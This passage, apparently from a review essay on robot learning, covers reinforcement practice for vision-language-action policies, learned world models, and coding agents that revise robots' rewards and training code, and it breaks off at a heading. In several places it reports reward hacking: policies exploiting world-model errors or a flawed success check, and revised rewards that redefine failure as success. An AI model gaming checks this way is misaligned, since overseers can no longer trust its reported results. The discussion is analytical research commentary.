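Clearer evidence of new behaviour comes from a simulator. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the same VLA to pick up an object and put it in or on another. One copy imitated a motion planner, a program that computes a path to the target. The other started from 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO, earning a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. The simulator reset the scene and checked the result.

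The copy that learned by imitation stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. At that point, the two copies did about equally well on the objects and tables used in training, but the one that had practised did 42.6% better on new ones. Practice made little difference with new textures and visual noise. It helped noticeably with unfamiliar objects, and it helped most when the robot or the objects started in unfamiliar positions, or when the object moved during the attempt.

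Liu and colleagues found that when a grasp failed or the object moved, the imitator carried on as if nothing had happened, while the policy that had practised went back and tried again. They suggest that the planner's demonstrations hardly ever contained such mistakes, so the imitator had almost no recoveries to copy. During training, the practising policy also moved through more of the workspace and turned its gripper to more angles, while the imitator stayed close to the planner's paths.

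So practice can produce behaviour that the task's demonstrations lacked, but there are two reasons not to read too much into this result. First, the VLA's pretraining included a large public collection of robot recordings, some of which may well show people grasping twice. Second, the demonstrations came from a motion planner. Human demonstrators fumble and recover, so their demonstrations are more likely to include such behaviour already. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planned demonstrations may not capture the variety of human ones, and that they tested one kind of task, only in simulation.

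In their experiment, the VLA did badly at first without the 140 demonstrations and needed about twice as many simulated steps, but it ended up about as good. A low initial success rate therefore slows learning but doesn't necessarily limit the final result. Practice from a weak start can still fail, though. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), standard PPO without further demonstrations collapsed on roughly half of the tasks. A version that kept copying ten demonstrations and its own good attempts reached an average success rate of 93%, compared with 70% for imitation alone with the same ten demonstrations and 89% with a hundred.

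Those practised attempts were also shorter than the imitator's, and the paper suggests that RL may find better strategies than the demonstrated ones. Shorter attempts could equally come from the same strategy with fewer pauses. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its policy came to move objects in a way its demonstrations didn't show. This would contradict the support argument only if the starting policy practically never moved objects that way. Checking this would require counting how often the movement occurred before practice began.

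### Two recordings of an air fryer

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested in *π0.7* whether a robot could do new tasks by recombining skills it already had, without practicing those tasks. Their VLA has about 5 billion parameters. It learned from demonstrations on many kinds of robot, human video, web data and the robots' own attempts, including failures and the recordings from RECAP's practice rounds. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from poor attempts too, as RECAP's own labels did.

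The model managed some short tasks that nobody had deliberately collected robot data for, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. It failed at longer ones. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper.

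The robot did much better when a person talked it through the job one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a second policy on the recorded instructions to take the person's place. With this policy, the robot worked by itself about as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had teleoperated it through the task. A person supplied the task and the plan, the model supplied the movements, and there was no reward.

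The company also searched its data for where the robot had learned about air fryers. It found two episodes in which a robot closes one, along with some recordings from DROID, a public dataset. Similar appliances also appear in its human video, according to the paper. None of these looked much like what the robot did in the test, so the robot did more than replay a recording. But it had already done the separate steps of opening things, picking up food and pushing in a basket.

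The model's ability to recombine skills depended on people having recorded many different ones. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did substantially worse on new short tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

The model folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are long, heavy industrial machines, even though none of the company's folding data came from them. Nearly all of that data came from small, light arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had folded shirts with the small arms but never with the UR5e arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts. People using the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the model lowered the UR5e grippers straight down, which suits the larger arms better.

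Nobody had demonstrated that way of folding a shirt, and no reward had reinforced it. The network produced it by generalising across robots, with help from a second model that generated pictures of what the next stage should look like. The training data did include the large arms doing other jobs, so it may have included them gripping other things from above, but not a shirt.

Ai and colleagues are careful about the word "unseen" because their dataset is so large that they can't be certain which tasks it contains under another name or as part of something else. They accept that the model may mainly be "remixing" what it has seen, but argue that this makes little practical difference, since a user can still ask for a new task without recording data for it. The distinction does matter to the support argument, because remixing explains the air fryer result without the model having to discover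 any new movement.

The model's success rates were mostly between 60% and 80% on new tasks and on familiar tasks with a new robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues suggest autonomous RL on the new task as one way to close the gap. A robot with a 60% success rate usually succeeds within a couple of attempts, so it would avoid the long waits for a first success that rule out learning a task from scratch through practice.

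## Can a robot practise inside a learned model of the world?

Practice in a hand-built simulator is fast and needs no manual resets, but engineers struggle to model objects like shirts accurately. A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what the robot will observe after a given action, so a policy can practise on its predictions instead.

### How a world model learns

The training data are recordings of a robot's camera images together with its commands. For each moment, the network $M_\phi$ receives the recent images and the next $H$ actions, and learns to predict the images that followed:

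$$\min_\phi \; \sum_t \big\lVert M_\phi(o_{\le t},\, a_{t:t+H}) - o_{t+1:t+H} \big\rVert^2 .$$

A world model can learn from recordings that nobody has labelled, because each recording shows what happened next. Even recordings of failed attempts are useful. Many recent world models are video generators that refine random noise into images, much as a diffusion policy refines noise into actions. Others predict a compressed description of the scene, which takes less computation.

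An *imagined episode* begins with an image. The policy chooses actions, the model predicts the images that would follow, and the two steps repeat from the predicted images. Han and colleagues distinguish two uses for such predictions. A robot can compare the predicted results of several actions before it moves, or its policy can train on imagined episodes. Only training changes the policy, so a robot that just plans with a fixed model won't get better over time unless something else improves.

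### Comparing outcomes before acting

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a planner that needed little robot data. Its developers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID. A person gives the robot a picture of the desired result. If $z_g$ is the network's description of that picture and $\hat z_H$ its prediction after $H$ actions, the planner looks for

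$$\arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \big\lVert \hat z_H(a_1,\dots,a_H) - z_g \big\rVert .$$

*RoboJEPA* (2026), a follow-up that uses far more robot demonstrations, searches for a plan with the same kind of repeated sampling that Google's grasping arms used. The robot executes only the first action of the best plan, looks at the result and plans again.

In two laboratories, arms controlled by V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed objects without any training data from those arms. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), which is slow but much faster than the four minutes or so taken by a planner that generates full images. At that rate, the laundry robot would get about 12 actions in its 200-second attempt.

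The predictions also have to be accurate enough for the task. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that the newer V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 35.2% of the time on a set of robot-arm tasks and never completed the placing task. Replacing only its predictor raised the overall rate to 58.3%, and the paper's full system reached 86.1%. Its developers also built the benchmark, so the gap may be smaller on other tests.

### An hour of walking and ten hours of picking

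Earlier robots had used learned video models to plan short tasks. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) used a learned world model to train policies for four physical robots, without demonstrations or a simulator. While each robot moved, a computer kept training the world model on everything recorded so far. It also trained the policy on thousands of predicted 16-step sequences at a time, with a value function to estimate the reward beyond the last step.

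A four-legged Unitree A1 that started on its back used a world model to learn to roll over, stand up and walk within an hour. A standard RL method without a world model learned only to roll over. People wrote the five-term reward and moved the robot when it reached the edge of the training area. A world model isn't essential for learning to walk this quickly. Smith and colleagues' A1 learned in 20 minutes without one, although it had restricted joints and a ready-made policy for getting up.

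Two robot arms learned in 8 to 10 hours to move objects between bins at close to the pace of human operators. They earned 1 point for grasping an object, 10 for dropping it in the other bin and −1 for dropping it back in the same one. A string tied one arm's object to its gripper to keep the object from getting stuck, and the arm learned without a demonstration to pull the object out of a corner by the string. The arm moved in only a few fixed directions, so it could probably discover this by chance, which is much harder for a robot controlled by 14 continuous commands.

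### VLAW, one round at a time

DayDreamer's models started from nothing and each learned a single task. *VLAW* starts with π0.5 and a video model that its developers had pretrained on DROID. The robot is a single arm with five categories of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. People first recorded 25 demonstrations per category to fine-tune the policy. Each round then has four steps:

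1. The robot makes 50 real attempts per category. People reset the scene, and each attempt gets a success or failure label.
2. The world model trains on these attempts, along with the original DROID recordings so that it keeps its broader coverage. In the first round, the labels also train a vision-language model to judge success.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts per task, each starting from a real image. The judge keeps those it considers very likely successes.
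4. The policy trains on the successful attempts, both real and imagined, by behaviour cloning.

After two rounds, the system had used 125 demonstrations, 500 real attempts and about 5,000 imagined ones. The developers also trained a policy on the real successes alone:

| Success rate, % | Before practice | Real successes only | Real and imagined successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62 | 88 | 92 |
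| Wiping marks | 46 | 76 | 86 |
| Opening a book | 56 | 82 | 86 |
| Scooping snacks | 44 | 74 | 92 |
| Drawing a circle | 22 | 56 | 78 |
| Mean | 46.0 | 75.2 | 86.8 |

The mean success rate rose by 40.8 points, although the paper's abstract gives 39.2. Of the 40.8 points, 29.2 came from real practice alone and 11.6 from the imagined attempts. Each task was tested 50 times, so the gains in scooping and drawing are fairly convincing, but the 4-point gain in opening a book amounts to two more successes.

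Imagined practice helps partly because the policy can retry the same situation. After the robot failed to grasp the scoop in one real attempt, the world model generated 15 different attempts from the same starting image, so training could pick out any that worked. On a physical table, someone would have had to put every peanut back in its place before each retry.

### Short predictions or whole episodes

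Prediction errors add up. If each predicted chunk had, say, a 98% chance of being right, two in a row would both be right 96% of the time, but 20 in a row would all be right only 67% of the time. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore let their model predict at most two chunks in a row. They had a two-armed robot sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack a backpack and close a box.

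Two chunks are too short to show whether the task succeeds, so a separate value model $V$ scores the predicted images. The advantage of a chunk is the average predicted value minus the current one:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t).$$

If the current value is 0.40 and the predicted images have an average value of 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. The policy receives the advantage as a label, as in RECAP, but with ten levels instead of two.

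In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a learned world model to generate whole episodes rather than short predictions. They argue that short predictions make the reward hard to define accurately and easy for the policy to exploit. A learned classifier marks each episode as a success or failure. The policy learns by comparing attempts that began from the same image, and the system replaces any group of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

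The table compares the systems on physical robots. The fourth column shows a method that used the same robot data without imagined practice.

| Task | Real data | Demonstrations only | Same data, no imagined practice | With imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, sorting bricks | 3,063 demonstrations, 610 attempts | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| RISE, packing a backpack | 2,478 demonstrations, 507 attempts | 30% | 40% | 85% |
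| RISE, closing a box | 2,286 demonstrations, 524 attempts, 540 corrections | 35% | 60% | 95% |
| WMPO, fitting a square onto a peg | 200 demonstrations, 128 attempts | 53% | 60% | 70% |

The RISE gains are large, even allowing for only 20 test attempts per task. But RISE needed roughly a hundred times as many demonstrations per task as VLAW, and a lot of computing. Pretraining the video model took a week on 16 H100 chips, and each task then took about three days on eight. WMPO succeeded three more times in 30 attempts than the method without imagined practice, which could be luck. Its results in simulation are stronger. With 1,280 attempts per task for training, its average success rate rose from 33.6% to 57.6%, while the best method without a world model reached 42.4%.

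Zhu and colleagues also found that practice produced a behaviour absent from the task's demonstrations. When the square hit the peg in simulation, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out, while the practised policy lifted the square, realigned it and tried again. The original policy's failures had trained the world model to simulate collisions, so the policy could practise recovering from them.

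### Where new information comes from

An imagined episode is calculated from a starting image, a policy and a world model. It can combine the information in them in new ways, but it adds no new observations of the world. Suppose a drawer opens only if the robot lifts the handle, while every drawer in the model's training recordings slides straight out. The model will predict that a straight pull works and repeat that mistake in a thousand imagined pulls, whereas one real pull would reveal it. Han and colleagues likewise argue that generating more episodes can't make up for a physical variable that the model never observed.

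A world model has to infer its rules from recordings, so it may be wrong about exactly what the robot needs to learn. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it was given rules that determined the result of every move. Practice in a world model can still help a policy learn more from the same real attempts. In the VLAW experiment, the two policies that practised drew on the same number of real attempts, and the one that also had imagined practice did better.

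Pretraining supplies some of the missing facts. In a side experiment by Yang and colleagues, the success rate on brick sorting fell from 70% to 15% when they left out their video model's pretraining. Broad video might also help with the flick. A model could simulate a million flicks without waiting for a lucky success on a real robot. But if its robot recordings show only tugging, its predictions of how the shirt lands depend on whatever video of moving cloth it was trained on. DYNA-2's developers also rely on human video to teach how objects move.

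If a robot's world model doesn't capture something, the robot has to learn it through further contact with the world. One of the robot arms in DayDreamer had practised after dark, and its performance dropped when sunlight reached the scene. It recovered after about five more hours of practice, which let its world model train on images in the new light.

### When the policy exploits the model's mistakes

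Even a model that is right on average can mislead a robot that looks for the best prediction. Write the predicted value of an action as

$$\hat V(a) = V(a) + e(a),$$

where $V(a)$ is the true value and $e(a)$ the error. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The action that looks best will look about 25 points better than it is, because the search has picked the luckiest error.

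Training on imagined episodes can make this worse. Each update makes the policy choose overrated actions more often, which can lead it into situations where the model had few recordings to learn from and makes larger errors. Han and colleagues warn that a stronger policy may therefore reach the situations where the model is least reliable.

World models also tend to predict success too often, since most recordings are demonstrations in which the task goes well. *VLAW* tested this by replaying real actions in its world model and comparing the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The test used 50 clips in which the robot touched an object, 30 of them successes and 20 failures. After extra training on expert demonstrations alone, the model predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures, so a policy practising in it would be rewarded for some grasps that miss.

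Adding the robot's own attempts to the training data cut those false successes from 11 to 1. It also increased the number of real successes that the model wrongly predicted as failures, from 2 to 4 out of 30. This is the most direct measurement of a remedy, but it covers only 50 short clips from tasks the model had trained on.

A model can generate more realistic video and still be worse for training a robot. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of their video model. One trained on batches containing many different actions in similar scenes, which should teach it how the action changes the outcome, and the other trained on ordinary mixed batches. On the robot's own tasks, the ordinary version's video was closer to real video by a standard measure (61 against 67, where lower is better). But a policy that practised in it sorted the bricks successfully only 40% of the time, compared with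 70% for a policy that practised in the other version. That other version predicted motion more accurately, which probably matters more than realism for learning to grasp a moving brick.

Mixing recorded data into imagined practice also helps, up to a point. In another brick-sorting test, the success rate was 5% when recorded data made up 10% of the training mix, 50% when it made up 60%, and 30% when it made up 90%. The policy forgot what it had learned from real experience when the share was too low, and according to Yang and colleagues, it stayed too close to the recorded behaviour to improve on it when the share was too high. They had to find the right share by trial and error. They also say their model can still predict physically impossible events in situations that are rare in its data.

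## Can AI agents improve the way robots learn?

Every result so far took trial and error like Yang and colleagues'. Someone chose the data, wrote the reward, read the logs when training failed and tried something else. Language models can now write and run programs, so they can do some of this work. The way a robot learns could then improve along with its skills.

### Two kinds of improvement

Han and colleagues separate the two with a pair of equations. Let $x_t$ be what the robot has learned by round $t$, such as its policy, its world model and any stored skills. Let $\varphi_t$ be the procedure that improves these things, including how the system collects experience, scores it and trains on it. With $D_t$ for the experience available in that round,

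$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t).$$

In the first equation, the procedure $\varphi$ uses experience to make the robot more capable. In the second, the system revises the procedure itself. Ordinary practice doesn't change $\varphi$. For example, RECAP gave Amin and colleagues' robots a new policy after each round, but the robots' experience didn't change how RECAP works. Recursive self-improvement starts when the revised procedure is used in the first equation to produce the next policy.

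A revision can be useless or harmful, so Han and colleagues grade such claims on four levels, according to the evidence for them. The examples here extend one of theirs, about a robot learning to grasp.

| Level | What the evidence has to show | Grasping example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: adaptation within a task | Feedback changes the current attempt, and the change disappears at the reset | The gripper closes on air, so the robot tries again 1 cm lower; after the reset it starts too high again |
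| L1: lasting gain in capability | Experience improves later, independent attempts | The policy trains on its failed grasps and picks up more mugs the following week |
| L2: inherited change of procedure | The system revises part of its learning procedure, and later training uses the revision | The system finds few slips in its training data, rewrites its rule for selecting data, and trains the next policy with the new rule |
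| L3: verified gain from the change | The revised procedure produces larger gains than the old one, from the same start and with the same resources | Two copies of one policy train for 20 hours each, one with each rule, and the copy with the new rule gains more on unfamiliar mugs |

For L3, let $J$ be the success rate on separate test tasks, and let $U^B_\varphi(x_0)$ be the robot that procedure $\varphi$ produces from the starting point $x_0$ within a budget $B$. The gain from a procedure, and the advantage of a revised procedure $\varphi'$ over the original, are

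$$G(\varphi) = J\big(U^B_\varphi(x_0)\big) - J(x_0), \qquad \Delta G = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\varphi') - G(\varphi)\big].$$

If both copies start at 60%, and the old rule raises one to 70% while the new rule raises the other to 78%, $\Delta G$ is 8 points. $\Delta G$ would also be positive if the copy under the old rule fell to 50% and the copy under the new rule fell to 55%, so Han and colleagues also require the new rule to improve its copy.

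The budget covers robot time, human time, computing, energy and resets, including what is spent on failed attempts and rejected revisions. Researchers can give both procedures the same recordings to test how well each one uses data, or let each collect its own, which also tests how well it chooses what to practise. Researchers must also document that the system produced the revision, because a better training method installed by an engineer would also produce a positive $\Delta G$.

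### A language model that writes rewards

The reward is one of the easier parts of a robot's training procedure for a language model to revise, because it is often only a few lines of code. In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote a reward, a simulated robot trained on it, and the model used the training statistics to revise the code.

For example, suppose the first reward for picking up a mug is $-d$, where $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the mug. The policy learns to hold the gripper beside the mug without lifting it. The statistics show that $d$ has fallen almost to zero while the mug's height $h$ hasn't changed, so the language model changes the reward to $-d + 5h$. The next policy gets more reward if it lifts the mug.

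Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENPIRE* that Eureka depended on a simulator that ran thousands of attempts a minute. DrEureka (2024) also had a language model set the ranges for domain randomisation, which Akkaya and colleagues' program had adjusted automatically. DrEureka still made all its revisions in simulation before moving to a physical robot, so it couldn't use failures on the real machine to improve the reward.

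If a system revises a reward and reuses it, Han and colleagues count that as an inherited change of procedure, even if the method for writing rewards stays the same. They also warn that a new reward can raise the score by redefining failure as success. The test therefore has to use the physical outcome, such as whether the mug left the table.

### Giving agents a laboratory

Xiao and colleagues at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley built ENPIRE to run this kind of loop on physical robots. It uses *coding agents*, language models that can write a program, run it, read the result and try again. The robots' tasks include pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics processor in its socket and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

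In the first phase, an agent builds the practice environment with human help. The environment needs limits on the arms' movements, a check for success and a way to reset the scene. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. The agent then writes the check using existing tools, such as a network that outlines named objects in an image. For the zip tie, the check uses two cameras to determine whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view can be misleading. For the pin, it combines the camera image with the gripper's height and an estimate of the force.

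The agent writes the reset in a similar way. Before each attempt at pin insertion, a program picks up a pin and holds it above the hole, so the policy practises only the hardest part. After people have assessed the check and the reset, the agents can't change either, but a policy could still exploit a flaw in the check, as the drawer-opening policies did with Robometer.

The second phase runs without human intervention. Each agent receives the task and a goal, such as 50 successes in a row, along with a codebase for training policies and internet access. It reads research papers, forms a hypothesis, edits the training code, runs the new policy on the robot and examines the videos and logs. It can write control rules directly, use behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning, or combine these methods.

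The laboratory has eight identical stations, each with two arms, its own computer and its own agent. The agents share their code through Git, a system for tracking and merging changes, and can copy what has worked at another station.

In one run on pin insertion, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few of them produced most of the progress. The most effective idea raised the average success rate by 10.8 points. It was a penalty that keeps a policy trained by reinforcement learning close to the behaviour it copied. Changing the batch size later added 0.9 points. RL Token uses a similar penalty, so the agents' best idea was to apply a known technique in the right place.

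### What ENPIRE's results mean

With eight stations instead of one, the time to reach the full score on Push-T fell from about five hours to two, and pin insertion fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The larger fleet uses more robot time in total, about 16 station-hours on Push-T compared with five for the single station. Each robot is also idle for a larger share of the time because the agents spend longer reading one another's work. The amount of text they process grows faster than the number of stations.

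Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. An attempt counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of success on each one would complete the task within eight tries 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that the tries aren't independent, because the robot sees what went wrong, and that recovery matters in real use. That is reasonable, but the 99% still isn't comparable with a success rate that allows a single try.

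The target of 50 successes in a row also leaves some doubt about the exact success rate. A policy that succeeds 94% of the time has about a 5% chance of such a streak, and the agents test many policies, which makes it more likely that one reaches the target by luck.

Simulation was a poor guide to which agents would work on a physical robot. Xiao and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6. All three solved Push-T in simulation by writing control rules, but two failed on the physical robot. They explain that friction, contact and the robots' movements vary between attempts and between machines, which makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its latest change helped. On later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine several learning methods.

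### Repairing programs and keeping the repairs

An agent can also improve a robot without training a policy. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a program for each task, using functions people provided for finding objects, planning paths and moving the arm. If the program fails, the agent can inspect a record of every function call, with camera images from just before and after each call.

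In one simulated task, the robot found a radio on a table but never reached it. The record showed that the robot kept choosing positions too close to the table, so the path planner rejected them. The agent wrote a routine that approaches from several angles, and the robot picked up the radio. The system then stored the repair as a reusable skill, with a description of the failure it fixes. Before a skill enters the library, a second agent has to reproduce its success.

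These detailed records made the biggest difference. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, they raised the average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%. Searching over several alternative programs raised it to 72%.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether skills from 90 short tasks helped with longer tasks that the system hadn't practised. The agent wrote one program for each new task and couldn't debug it. It succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent, and the rate rose as the skill library grew.

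They then gave an agent skills from simulation while it programmed a physical two-armed robot of a different type. The amount of text that a language model processes, counted in tokens, shows how much debugging the agent needed:

| Task on the physical robot | Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Tokens without, millions | Tokens with, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
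| Lifting a drinks can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| Opening and pushing a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 | 81.7 |

In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra learned to turn a real Rubik's Cube with the two-armed robot over three attempts in a single session. It failed to solve the cube on the first attempt and solved it on the other two. The average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3, as the agent added notes on how to hold the cube and recover from slips. A person supplied initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene, and the agent could call a standard solver for the sequence of moves. Three minutes a turn is very slow, but the agent made its first successful turns within an hour. OpenAI's robot hand needed months of simulated training for its one-handed version of the task.

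### Writing code around a frozen policy

*RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the trained policy and has Claude Opus 5 write the code around it, often called a *harness*. At each step, the harness decides whether to follow the policy, call a vision tool or command the arm directly. After each round of simulated practice, Claude analyzes the failures and rewrites the code. The system keeps a new version only if it scores higher on the practice episodes, and it stops after at most five rounds.

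Across ten combinations of policy and benchmark, the average success rate rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in new scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks. The averages conceal large differences, as these results for new scenes show:

| Policy and benchmark | Policy alone | With the evolved code |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA on WidowX, benchmark not in its training data | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| X-VLA on VLABench, benchmark not in its training data | 7.3% | 52.6% |
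| SmolVLA on RoboCerebra, trained on this benchmark | 20.0% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 on rearranged LIBERO tasks | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| RLDX-1 on RoboCasa365, trained on this benchmark | 27.9% | 27.8% |

The VLABench figures include partial credit. On WidowX, X-VLA commanded the gripper to stay open at every step, so the evolved code bypassed the policy and controlled the arm itself. That result shows what Claude Opus 5 can do with vision tools, but shows little about whether it can improve a learned policy. Without the two X-VLA results, the average still rises from 11% to 37%.

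The code helps much less when the policy already works well. When Wu and colleagues put one shared program around versions of X-VLA trained on each benchmark, the average rose only from 45.9% to 47.0%. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports a similar contrast in simulation. Evolved code raised success at putting a carrot on a plate from 25% to 100%, but success at picking up a drinks can went from 95% to 93%.

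RoboArchitect's code can also keep a memory between attempts. In one case it recorded how far up an object the fingers had closed, as a percentage of its height. The robot failed to lift a carrot when it gripped 18% of the way up, but gripping at 45% worked for both the carrot and an aubergine. It could then apply that proportion to an object it hadn't handled before.

### Has any system reached L3?

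Han and colleagues don't place any named system at L3 or any other level, but their criteria allow a rough placement. RECAP and AgiBot's 16-robot fleet fit L1 because they show lasting gains from a fixed procedure. RoboArchitect also fits L1, because its control code changes while the loop that rewrites the code stays the same. Eureka and ENPIRE could reasonably be placed at L2, since later training uses reward or training code that the system revised. ASPIRE could be placed at either level, because its skills help the robot with its tasks and also help the agent debug its next program.

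The test with the physical drawer comes close to an L3 comparison. The same language model attempted the same task with and without a skill from earlier practice. Without it, the model used four times as many tokens and still failed, so a larger debugging budget doesn't explain the result. But Lu and colleagues chose each skill to match its task, so the drawer skill may have been a partial solution to that one problem rather than a better way of learning. A stronger test would give both agents the same budget on tasks that no skill in the library closely matches.

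ENPIRE offers another possible L3 gain. After the agents learned to insert pins, they wrote down what had worked, and new agents used these notes to reach a high success rate at seating the graphics processor. To confirm the gain, Xiao and colleagues would need to compare the new agents with others that had the same robot time but no notes.

A better learning procedure could greatly improve a robot's performance. Han and colleagues cite RoboCoach, which uses a world model to guide what a robot practises next. On three physical tasks, its success rate rose from 13% to 75%, while a version that spread its data collection evenly reached 30%. The comparison shows the value of choosing practice well, but L3 requires a system to improve its own way of choosing, which this result doesn't demonstrate.

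High task scores can't settle the question either. Han and colleagues list RoboDojo results from 28 September 2026 in which PhysicalRSI 1.0, a system that revises the code around a frozen model, came first with a success rate of 31.4%. GPT-6 Astra, working directly as an agent, scored 22.5%. Both are large advances on the 13.9% that *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reported, but a leaderboard measures how well a system does its tasks, not whether its revisions made it learn faster. Han and colleagues also cite a 2026 attempt in which an agent spent 123 rounds looking for new skills in simulation but didn't achieve its goal, even with human repairs along the way.

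### Where the agents' knowledge comes from

Coding agents make a robot's practice more autonomous. In ENPIRE's second phase, nobody has to label each attempt, reset the scene or adjust the training code, whereas FIND's robot needed rescuing every 12 minutes. People still do some work for each new task, and they built the robots, the vision tools, the motion planners and the first version of the training code.

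The agents' own knowledge also comes largely from people, because the models behind them learned from human text and code. When an agent adds a penalty to a training formula, the idea usually comes from decades of published research, and the robot's results show whether it works on that machine.

None of these systems uses the robot's experience to train the language model that improves the robot. They save what the robot learns as code, notes or a new policy, and the language model stays the same until its developer releases a better version. When Lu and colleagues changed only the language model in ASPIRE, its success rate on ten simulated tasks with rearranged objects was 15% with GPT-6 Luna, 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Claude Opus 5.5.

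An agent with human knowledge can still find behaviour that nobody demonstrated for the task. In one simulated task, the robot had to put an upright book under a low shelf. The human demonstrator held the book by its top edge, tilted it and slid it in. None of the four models that Lu and colleagues compared found that movement. Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote a program that knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked 68% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's program rolled the book flat, dropped it and pushed it in, which worked 22% of the time.

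A program can command a movement that a trained policy would almost never try, so it offers a way around the support argument. For example, an agent could write code to flick a shirt flat without waiting for the robot to try it by chance. The agent would still need functions that let the arms move fast enough and sensors that show how the cloth is moving. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the functions people provide limit what their agent can express. If a task needs a function that is missing, the agent has to approximate it or a person has to add it.

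## What does this show about the distance from general intelligence?

A coding agent that improves a robot still works with functions, checks and tasks that people gave it, and robots that learn from demonstrations depend on people even more. A sceptic can turn this into an argument about AI in general:

1. Most of a robot's skill comes from people.
2. Practice makes that skill faster and more reliable but doesn't extend it far.
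3. A generally intelligent system can acquire new skills without such help.
4. Today's robots are therefore far from general intelligence.

Even if the first three statements are true, they don't quite show that robots are far from general intelligence. A system that lacks a required ability isn't generally intelligent yet, but the ability might be easy to add, so the sceptic also has to show that adding it would be hard. The conclusion depends, too, on the definition of general intelligence and on whether "robots" means trained policies alone or includes the general models that now direct some of them.

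### Does it matter that people did the teaching?

People also learn most practical skills from other people. A trainee cook watches, copies, practises and takes corrections, and nobody counts that against the cook's intelligence. Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that experience and human data aren't exact opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience.

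The cook does need much less teaching than a robot. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this kind of difference. He defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, including skills for situations that it didn't anticipate. Without its weighting terms, his formula amounts to

$$\text{intelligence} \;\approx\; \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right].$$

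Generalisation difficulty is higher when the task differs more from what the system trained on. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system had before it started learning the task, and *experience* is the relevant information it received while learning.

Suppose two robots both learn to fold trousers 80% of the time. One starts with no useful knowledge and needs recordings that contain 1,000 units of information. The other needs only 10 units because its priors supply the other 990. The formula gives both the same score, even though the second robot looks like a much faster learner. Chollet warns that developers can raise a system's skill by adding data or built-in knowledge, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how well the system would learn the next one.

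GEN-1, for example, needs about one hour of robot data per task, but a measure of its efficiency should also count whatever part of its 500,000 hours of pretraining bears on the task. Nobody knows how large that part is. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general procedure can find that length. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) raises the same practical difficulty, because anyone who compares two agents has to decide how to weigh built-in structure against experience.

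The sceptic's standard is too strict, because people would fail a test that required them to learn everything without help. A more reasonable test would ask a robot to learn about as much as a person does, from about as little help. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests based on Chollet's ideas, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches human learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Robots that need hours of demonstrations for a single household task fall well short of ARC Prize's standard, whoever records them.

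### Has practice had a fair test?

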